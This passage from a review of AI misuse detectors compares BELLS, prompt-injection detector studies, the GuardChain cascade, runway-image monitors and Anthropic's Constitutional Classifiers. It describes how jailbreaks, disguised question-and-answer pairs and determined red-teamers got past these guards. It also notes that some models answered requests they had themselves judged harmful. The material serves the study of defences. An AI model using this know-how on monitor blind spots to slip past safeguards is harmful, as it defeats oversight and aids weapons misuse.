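| NeMo (guard using GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round, because its breakdown by category gives the very low figures to plain prompts.)

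LLM Guard caught 80% of the harmful requests embedded in jailbreaks but almost none of those worded plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such guards recognise the surface patterns of known jailbreaks with little understanding of the content. Their blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that some guards flagged everything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The post describes LLM Guard and Prompt Guard as specialised for jailbreaks and injected instructions, so neither was mainly meant to catch plain harmful requests. But an operator who used either as the only filter would rely on the model's own refusals for nearly every plainly worded harmful request.

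The overall BELLS score hides some of these errors. Half of it depends on avoiding false alarms on plain benign prompts, a quarter on catching plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on catching disguised harmful ones. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score 0.5. LLM Guard missed practically every plain harmful prompt but still scored 0.70, against 0.93 for GPT-4. Harmless prompts in jailbreak wording don't count towards the score, so the hot chocolate mistake doesn't lower a detector's score.

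GPT-4's first place also calls for some caution, because GPT-4 helped label the data. It sorted the prompts first, and people then checked the ones in the borderline and harmful groups. GPT-4 was unlikely to flag many of the prompts it had already sorted as benign. The team kept a separate evaluation set for GPT-4 to limit this problem.

The results by category are more useful for choosing a second detector. None of the six general models caught more than 30% of the harmful prompts in the "expert advice" category, and DeepSeek V3 caught only 3%. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which was tested only on plain prompts, caught 47%. It did worse than GPT-4 in each of the other ten categories. Under a veto rule, the two together would catch at least 47% of the "expert advice" prompts, compared with 30% for GPT-4 alone. That is a gain of at least five prompts, since each category has about 30. Llama Guard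 4 would also add false refusals. An operator who looked only at overall rates would have had no reason to try this pair.

General models also often failed to act on their own classifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own verdict on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half, often because the model answered a request it had classified as harmful. A separate call to the same model, asking only for a classification, can therefore stop some requests that the model would otherwise answer, even though both calls share their training. A vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but that test had only 100 prompts, so the gain is a few prompts at most.

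Much of this is now out of date. In June 2026, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that the best specialised guards had caught up with the best general models on plain harmful content. Both caught 93% to 96% of it with similarly few false alarms, and specialised guards typically ran about five times as fast. General models still did better on most of the jailbreak sets, but the closed commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times as much to run. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. Within a family of models, more capable versions did not reliably catch more, though newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms.

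The 93% to 96% figures come from fairly easy material, since Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful or clearly benign prompts. They also had a model paraphrase the machine-written prompts so that detectors couldn't score well by recognising another model's style. Their larger criticism of earlier benchmarks is that operators can't choose a detector on accuracy alone. A detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts but costs a dollar and takes three seconds per call can't replace one that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent in a tenth of a second.

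### The best detector changes with the test

Prompt injection is text meant to override an AI system's instructions, often placed in a document or web page the system reads. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on the same 694 prompts, repeated the training on three random splits of the data, and tested the detectors on four sets.

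They ranked the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A perfect detector has a macro-F1 of 1.

| Test set | Best detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa, a neural language model | 0.95 |
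| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, another neural language model | 0.75 |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | Word-frequency model | 0.81 |
| Large standard injection collection | Sentence-meaning model with hand-written rules | 0.73 |

A different detector performed best on each test set. The word-frequency model, the simplest of the group, came first on the set that Akinrele and Gowda made deliberately difficult, where harmless prompts contain suspicious words such as "ignore" and "system".

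The results are worse at thresholds that an operator might use. If RoBERTa can flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts, it catches 55% of attacks from familiar sources and 44% in the second set. If it can flag 5%, it catches 96% and 58%. Even these figures overstate how well it would work in practice, because Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold using results from the same test set, while an operator has to choose one before the new attacks arrive.

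LLM Guard's performance again depended on the test set. On the look-alike set, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On the standard injection collection, it caught more attacks at both rates than any of the detectors Akinrele and Gowda compared it with.

The study also added hand-written flags for suspicious phrases to the word-frequency model, which improved it on two of the sets. On the look-alike set, however, the flags cut the share of attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate from 54% to 5%, presumably because so many harmless prompts also triggered them. Combining RoBERTa's score with a fuller set of structural rules caused no similar drop, but the gain was small. At a 1% false alarm rate on the second set, detection rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. That variation can be very large.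 On the look-alike set, DeBERTa caught an average of 60% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over three runs.

### How far to trust the labels

All these figures depend on someone's decision about what is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 76 papers on red teaming defined harm. Five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to the classifier or judge they used.

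Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice matters. They ran two attacks on two small open models, using 520 harmful requests, and scored the same answers with eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack by hand and found 48 successes.

The eight evaluators gave a unanimous verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but nearly all of those were failed attacks. The 112 answers on which they disagreed contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks.

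A detector's total can be close to the human count even when it flags the wrong answers. OpenAI's moderation service counted 58 successes, compared with 48 in the human labels, but only 13 of them matched. It scored each answer without the request and flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounted for most of its misses. By its count, Llama-3 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2 (7.7% against 3.5%). By the count of the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, Llama-2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%). The human labels showed little difference (5.0% for Llama-3 and 4.2% for Llama-2).

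The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The human labels are not definitive, because one person assigned them and could not check every factual claim. For fake news, the annotator required a plausible harmful consequence, but for weapons or hacking, they counted an answer with steps even if the steps would not work. Another careful annotator might choose different rules. A gap of two or three points between detectors on a fixed test set may therefore reflect the labelling rules more than the detectors. The BELLS gap between 0.2% and 86.6% on plain harmful prompts is far too large for labelling rules to explain.

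### GuardChain

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a full combination of detectors. Their system, GuardChain, is a cascade with three stages:

1. A filter looks for fixed text patterns, which takes less than a millisecond.
2. LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees, scores the prompt from word and character frequencies. It runs on an ordinary processor.
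3. Mamba-130M, a small neural language model, examines what is left. It needs a graphics processor (GPU), which costs more.

Each stage blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one that scores below 0.35, and escalates anything in between to the next stage. Every stage can therefore block or allow a prompt, whereas the first stage of a simple cascade can only allow it or send it on.

The case for combining these detectors is that only 23% of the errors made by Mamba and a word-frequency classifier similar to LightGBM overlapped on familiar data. That is still well above chance, although Majhi and colleagues describe the two as failing on largely separate inputs. Each detector was wrong on roughly 230 to 250 of 5,924 prompts, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten. An overlap of 23% means both were wrong on about 55 to 90 prompts, depending on whether it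 is a share of each detector's errors or of all their errors together. This is about six to nine times the number expected by chance. Even so, each detector was right about most of the prompts that the other got wrong, so a good combination could avoid many of these errors.

GuardChain achieved little of that possible improvement. The familiar test below draws on the same nine public collections as the training data. The unseen test uses five collections that Majhi and colleagues left out when they trained LightGBM.

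| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, unseen sources | Delay on familiar sources | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 49 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 24 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 | 49 ms | $13.54 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 0.573 | 33 ms | $3.58 (unseen sources) |

On familiar sources, GuardChain was less accurate than either of its main components. Nearly all of the loss came from putting the pattern filter in front of LightGBM, which reduced F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. Adding Mamba at the end recovered 0.002, because only 1.9% of prompts reached it. The low overlap between the two detectors' errors helped little because so few of LightGBM's mistakes were passed to Mamba.

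The unseen sources contain 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The first two stages let through 2,307 of the attacks. Mamba caught 397 of those, and the remaining 1,910 (60% of all attacks) got past the whole system. Most of those 1,910 can't have reached Mamba, since only about 670 prompts did. Majhi and colleagues call the problem "confident miscalibration". LightGBM gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it scores an unfamiliar attack as clearly harmless instead of doubtful, and the cascade escalates only doubtful cases. Widening the band of scores that count as doubtful, from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint, raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573.

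These unseen collections are largely harmful requests in plain words, while much of the training data was jailbreaks. BELLS found this weakness in LLM Guard. A prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI, the company behind LLM Guard, scored 0.004 on the same test.

Mamba, the single model, had the higher F1 at 0.981, but F1 is a poor guide when 97% of the prompts are attacks. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.985. Mamba missed 2.5% of attacks and flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, while GuardChain missed 60% of attacks and flagged seven harmless prompts. Few operators would accept either, and the results don't show which system would do better if both had the same false refusal rate.

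GuardChain saves money, but somewhat less than it appears to. Majhi and colleagues estimate costs from running times and the list prices of rented servers, and their $3.58 figure appears to include only the last stage's cost for escalated prompts. Adding the cost of running LightGBM on those prompts gives about $4.15, still well below the $6.80 for running Mamba on every prompt. However, GuardChain was slower than Mamba alone because LightGBM takes twice as long per prompt.

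A third test used text with altered spelling and invisible characters. The paper gives LightGBM a score of 0.948 on this test in its main results but 0.35 in an appendix, so it is hard to conclude much from the test.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

All of GuardChain's stages read the same prompt. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined monitors that use different information. They monitored a neural network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits for a normal approach. Another compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third reads the network's internal values, much as a probe does in a language model. The monitors are combined by a veto rule,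 so any of them can reject an image.

On 2,212 synthetic images, the network made an error on 20.2%. The monitors had the following effects, as shares of all images:

| Monitor | Errors removed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The separate gains add up to 12.7%, and the combination achieved 9.7%, about three quarters of that. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. Even independent monitors would catch some of the same errors, and with these individual rates they would remove 10.2% together. The observed result is therefore close to what independence predicts, which is much better than most of the software and detectors described so far did.

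The false alarms accumulated in much the same way. Together, the three monitors rejected 39% of correct results (31.1 of every 79.8), and errors still remained on 10.5% of images. Dario and colleagues say that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The monitors may also have looked nearly independent because they rejected images almost at random, which is not a useful kind of diversity. Together they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 8.2% instead of 9.7%, so the monitors were only a little better than chance. The position monitor rejected 20.5% of images and caught 23% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly selective, rejecting 10.6% of images and catching 20% of the errors.

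A second test, on artificially degraded images, gives a better reason to keep different kinds of monitor. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7%. The image-property monitor rejected every image, which is crude but sensible when the network is wrong this often. Dario and colleagues suggest that internal values become unreliable when the input disturbs the network itself, a weakness that a check on the input alone doesn't have.

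### The case for one strong detector

These studies give some support to working on the best detector first. In the landing study, adding the other two monitors to the one that reads internal values removed errors on another 5.7% of images but also rejected correct results on another 24.5%. In GuardChain, the pattern filter did more harm than good on familiar data. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, likewise found that combining diverse monitors helps less as the monitors become more competent.

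Better training data can also improve detection more than adding another stage. When Majhi and colleagues trained Gemma on four collections, it scored 0.795 on the other five, but when they trained it on a mixture of all nine, it scored 0.997 on the same test. By comparison, adding Mamba to the first two stages of GuardChain raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Mamba's high score may also be partly due to its training data, because Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of it for all their tests.

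But the operator has to know which attacks to train on. On the familiar test alone, Gemma was the best choice and LightGBM was a close and much cheaper second, but LightGBM missed about three quarters of the attacks from unseen sources. A different detector did best on each of Akinrele and Gowda's four test sets. A strong detector is worth having, but a fixed test can show only that it is strong on the kinds of prompt in the test. A second detector is most useful on other kinds of prompt, provided that the combination rule passes them to it.

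The comparison that would help most with this decision is to set the single detector and the combination to the same false refusal rate, then count what each misses on material new to both. Neither GuardChain nor the landing study does this, though the data is easy to collect.

### Nobody adapts to a fixed test

A fixed test set gives every detector the same inputs. Researchers can list the prompts that two detectors both miss, try a veto rule or a cascade on the stored scores, and repeat these tests whenever a vendor releases a new version. None of this requires a live service or a team of attackers, which makes a fixed test set a good way to reject a bad pair of detectors early.

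The same feature limits the results, because the prompts do not change in response to the detectors. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks that a program has tuned against a particular model, since a detector's score on them would partly reflect that model. This makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it removes the attacks in which someone searches for a weakness. BELLS includes prompts that an attacking model refined step by step, but the refinement was over before the guards received them.

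Most of these tests also consist of single messages, but Majhi and colleagues tested detectors on 500 scripted conversations that lead up to a harmful request over five turns. In 71% of them, one word-frequency classifier flagged nothing until the last message, so it would have missed an attacker who stopped one turn earlier. LightGBM flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn, but the conversations followed a few templates, and a real attacker would vary the wording.

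GuardChain missed 60% of the attacks from unseen sources although nobody had designed them to beat it. An adaptive attacker would probably do better.

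## Paid human attackers against complete systems

Paying people to attack the complete system, and letting them adapt as they go, is a harder test than running a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic has done this with a series of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic changed what the detectors read or how the system combined their scores between versions, so the designs can be compared under human attack.

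The tests look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. According to Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025, a non-expert would probably need weeks or months and dozens of questions to make a weapon, so a trick that extracts one answer is much less useful than one that keeps working.

### The first version, January 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts help acquiring certain chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Further steps translate and paraphrase them, and automated red teaming adds new attacks. To cover a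 new kind of harm, the team changes the constitution and regenerates the data.

Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. The output classifier checked the answer as the model produced it, without access to the request. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated whether the whole answer would be harmful. Either classifier could veto the exchange on its own.

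Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs paid security tests, to invite 405 people to attack this system, and about 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got all ten forbidden questions answered. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of work, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the graders required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant got six of the questions answered across all their attempts.

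One report seemed to succeed, but it depended on a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger, eleven-month failure outside the detectors. Attacking the classifiers would not have revealed it, because they were not running on those chats.

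The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would be unacceptable in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a smaller, better calibrated version focused on chemical weapons, using many more examples of harmless content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and in an automated test it cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this later version with the low refusal rate.

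Sharma and colleagues also measured directly what the second detector added, by running a sample of prompts from the bounty programme against different configurations. About 14% succeeded against a model protected only by its own safety training, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that succeeded with the input classifier alone, even though both classifiers were trained from the same constitution. That is a good result for a second layer, but these were old attacks, and nobody was adapting them to each configuration.

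In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. By the May 2025 report's estimate, each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

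Anthropic points out that participants learned from its automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Why two detectors left a gap

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that further testing exposed a weakness in this design. Some exchanges look harmless unless the question and answer are read together, but the input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer.

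A question and an answer can be harmful only in combination. For example, an instruction to heat a mixture slowly and keep stirring could belong to a custard recipe or to a procedure for making something dangerous. The input classifier can stop a harmful combination only by refusing everyone who asks the question, and the output classifier only by cutting off the answer wherever it appears. No choice of thresholds solves this, because the harm depends on both texts and each classifier receives only one. Both will miss such an exchange, even if separate teams built them from different data.

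Disguising an exchange in this way makes the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The size of the difference between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

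The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. The team replaced both earlier detectors with their input classifier, which they ran on the whole exchange without any special training. This used 50% more compute than the earlier pair because the input classifier was larger than the old output classifier.

This supports the view that one good detector is better than two mediocre ones. The single exchange classifier had a lower rate of serious breaches than the two detectors it replaced, and it refused about half as much live traffic. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from reading both sides of the exchange. The team says an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only classifier, but they chose the simpler design, so we don't know what the second detector would have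 added.

### From one classifier to a cascade with a probe

Cunningham and colleagues next reduced the compute the exchange classifier needed by putting a model about a third of its size in front of it. The smaller model had a low threshold and passed on about 10% of exchanges. This two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from an updated second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline, which cut compute threefold even without a cascade.

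The first stage used about 77% of the remaining computation and spent nearly all its time processing harmless conversations. The team therefore replaced it with a probe that multiplies the activations from every layer of the protected model by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate classifier with only four billion parameters.

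The difficulty was in training it. Each training label applies to a complete exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer that is still in progress. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate that shared beginning as halfway harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the error at token t the weight

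w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where z_t is the probe's score at that token, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all the positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident alarm in a harmless conversation is very costly. The averaging prevents one odd word from stopping an answer.

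The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system calculates 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score) and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The scores are log odds, so zero means that harm and no harm are equally likely according to the detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system blocks anything with a combined score above zero and that the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. A classifier score of −1 makes the combined score 0.65, and the system stops the answer, while a classifier score of −3 makes it −0.25, and the answer continues. The classifier can therefore override the probe's alarm, but only if it assigns a fairly low probability to harm.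 As in any cascade, it has no effect on traffic that the first stage does not escalate, which is 94.5% of the total here.

When 5.5% of traffic goes to a classifier that uses three units of compute, the average is 0.165 units, compared with 1.3 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the eightfold saving the team reports. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1% to the compute Claude Opus 4 uses.

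Google has studied a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe followed by a language model, with two thresholds on the probe's score. Only exchanges that score between the thresholds go to the language model. The probe blocks or allows the rest on its own, like the early stages of GuardChain.

### Do the probe and the classifier miss different attacks?

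The final design depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers tried to get information about weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. The team set each detector and each combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and counted the successful attacks. The studies of GuardChain and the aircraft monitors lacked such a comparison.

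Attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the best result, much better than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers took more compute and helped only modestly.

The team also compared how the detectors ranked the attacks by how suspicious they looked. The rankings of the probe and the larger text classifier agreed less than those of the two text classifiers. This fits the theory of deliberate differences, because the text classifiers use the same kind of information and the probe uses a different kind. Training probably doesn't explain the lower agreement, because the probe learned from the same kind of exchanges as the text classifiers, with labels from another Constitutional Classifier.

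The rank correlation covers all the attacks, including the many that both detectors catch easily, so it doesn't measure the correlation between misses, which determines the joint miss rate. Two detectors could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same hard ones. The lower attack success rate against the combination is better evidence, but the team chose the weights for each pair by minimising attack success on the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This effect is probably small for the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did almost as well and the final system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are close to equal.

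The probe's higher rate of false alarms on harmless scientific questions is a more serious concern. Calibration on everyday conversations doesn't show this, because few of them are about laboratory work. Part of the probe's apparent skill may come from a tendency to flag biology and chemistry in general, which would catch different attacks than the text classifier does but would also inconvenience scientists.

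Anthropic's summary also says that attackers will find internal activations much harder to manipulate than text. A fixed set of attacks can't establish that, because nobody was trying to manipulate the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which uses probes to detect help with hacking, leaves open whether the approach transfers to other deployed systems. It adds that biological weapons would need their own training data, policies and tests.

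### Counting breaches per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues gave human attackers eight questions about weapons. A language model graded the answers against rubrics, which listed the details that usually appear when a model without safeguards answers the same question. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the points of a typical unguarded answer. The team called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The largest reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

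Some systems received far more attacks than others, so comparing their total vulnerabilities would be misleading. The team instead used the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They excluded people who had 5% or fewer of their queries blocked, since some of them might have been using the programme's access to Claude for other work.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
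|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a newer implementation of the 2025 design, not the prototype that the 405 invited attackers faced. The paper gives no intervals. The intervals in the table are exact Poisson intervals, which assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of success.

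The final system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four. But that rate is based on only one vulnerability, which is very little evidence. Its interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the measured rates of the other three systems. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest, it would still have one or none of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it received far fewer queries.

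The case for reading the question and answer together is a little stronger. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The figures give almost no basis for ranking the three systems against each other.

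Even these calculations are generous, because the queries weren't independent. The final system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every half minute. Many of them must have been small variations on one idea, and testing many variations on a bad idea reveals less about a system than testing the same number of different ideas. The intervals therefore understate the real uncertainty.

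The test conditions also changed from one system to the next:

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Access for attackers | Limited credits | Limited credits | No credits needed | No credits needed |
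| Sample questions with rubrics | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The questions could matter more, since replacing half of a set can easily shift the results. In the 2025 programme, the hardest of the ten questions yielded only four successful reports and the easiest more than 30.

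The changes in access and payment bias the comparison in both directions. People who no longer use up credits can send more queries for each idea, which lowers the discovery rate even if the system is no safer. But sample questions and larger rewards for universal attacks should help and motivate attackers, making the later systems look worse. Nobody can say which effect was larger. A fairer comparison would randomly assign attackers to the systems, with the same questions and payments, over the same few weeks.

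Time to discovery is also inconclusive. The paper notes that the quickest serious breach of the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest for any other system. But the final system had only one such breach, and a system with five is more likely to have had a quick one. The average time for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours.

The evidence that the final system uses less computing power is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. It uses a small fraction of the computing power of the others, and no plausible difference in test conditions would reverse that. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic cut the computing power its filters need to about one-fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses, with no sign that they became easier to break.

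### What happened to refusals

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and would have refused 0.05% of queries. This figure includes any harmful queries that it was right to refuse, so wrongful refusals would have been at most 0.05% of queries.

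In its summary, Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which added 0.38 percentage points. The older figure represents 19 conversations in a sample of only 5,000, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. It was also measured with a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons.

The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the team's newer version of the two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic, but higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science could explain part of the increase over the cascade, but the figures also cover different models and periods. The first three systems' rates come from their first week of live use. All four rates are low enough that most users won't notice, though refusals will be concentrated among chemists and biologists.

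### Partial breaches and the grader

When Anthropic announced the first results, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak. He argued that an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. The definition of a high-risk vulnerability partly meets this objection, because it requires answers to only six of the eight questions. An attack that works perfectly on five questions still does not qualify, nor does one that extracts only the single detail an expert lacks.

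Five answers may not be much use to an attacker who needs reliable help at dozens of steps. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and says it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

The count also treats all vulnerabilities that pass the threshold as equal. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for hacking-related jailbreaks rates four things separately: how much an attack adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The discovery rate reflects the number of tasks fairly well and gives some indication of how easily others could find the attack. But a breach that any novice can repeat would count the same as one that takes days of expert adjustment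 for each question.

The rubric grader is also a detector, and it produces both false positives and false negatives. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports in the 2025 programme had exploited the grading more than the safeguards, for instance by giving very long answers that scored points through their length. Such answers make a system look weaker than it is. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. These refusals can hide a successful attack, although most participants ran the grader again.

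An answer could pass the rubric with less detail than an unguarded model would have provided. In the public demonstration, successful answers to one question averaged 6.0 points, against 9.6 for a model without safeguards. Attackers had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the gap doesn't show how much detail they could have extracted. For the two later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail in the unguarded model's answer.

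### Experts outside the bounty programme

Against the system with separate classifiers, attackers found four strategies that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after 27 hours on average. They found one such strategy against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the final system. For the two-stage cascade, the paper reports only that no single attack got answers to every question about as full as an unguarded model's. This is a stricter test, so an attack may still have reached half the detail on all eight.

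According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* had presented this cascade as the finished production system and claimed that it protected against universal jailbreaks, because no attack in more than 560,000 queries had elicited comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. The published abstract makes the same claim about the final system, based on about a third as many queries. Both abstracts reported the bounty results accurately, but the earlier results were a poor guide to what more determined attackers could do.

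Government testers have had similar success. According to Anthropic's account of its work with the US and British AI institutes, the institutes found universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences. They also built software that improves an attack step by step, and used it to turn a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak. People with more time and better tools than the typical bounty participant evidently find attacks that others miss. The discovery rate is an average over the people who took part, so it can't be applied to a well-funded group.

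In practice, Anthropic treats these results as provisional. The Risk Report says that the bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active attackers a month since May 2025 and now pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. By February 2026, the programme and outside testers had both found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped, and knew of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly.

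Anthropic has also added other kinds of detectors. In October 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a method in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after it has answered. At a 1% false alarm rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classed as potentially harmful. Since June it had also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

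## Automated attacks on each layer and on the assembled stack

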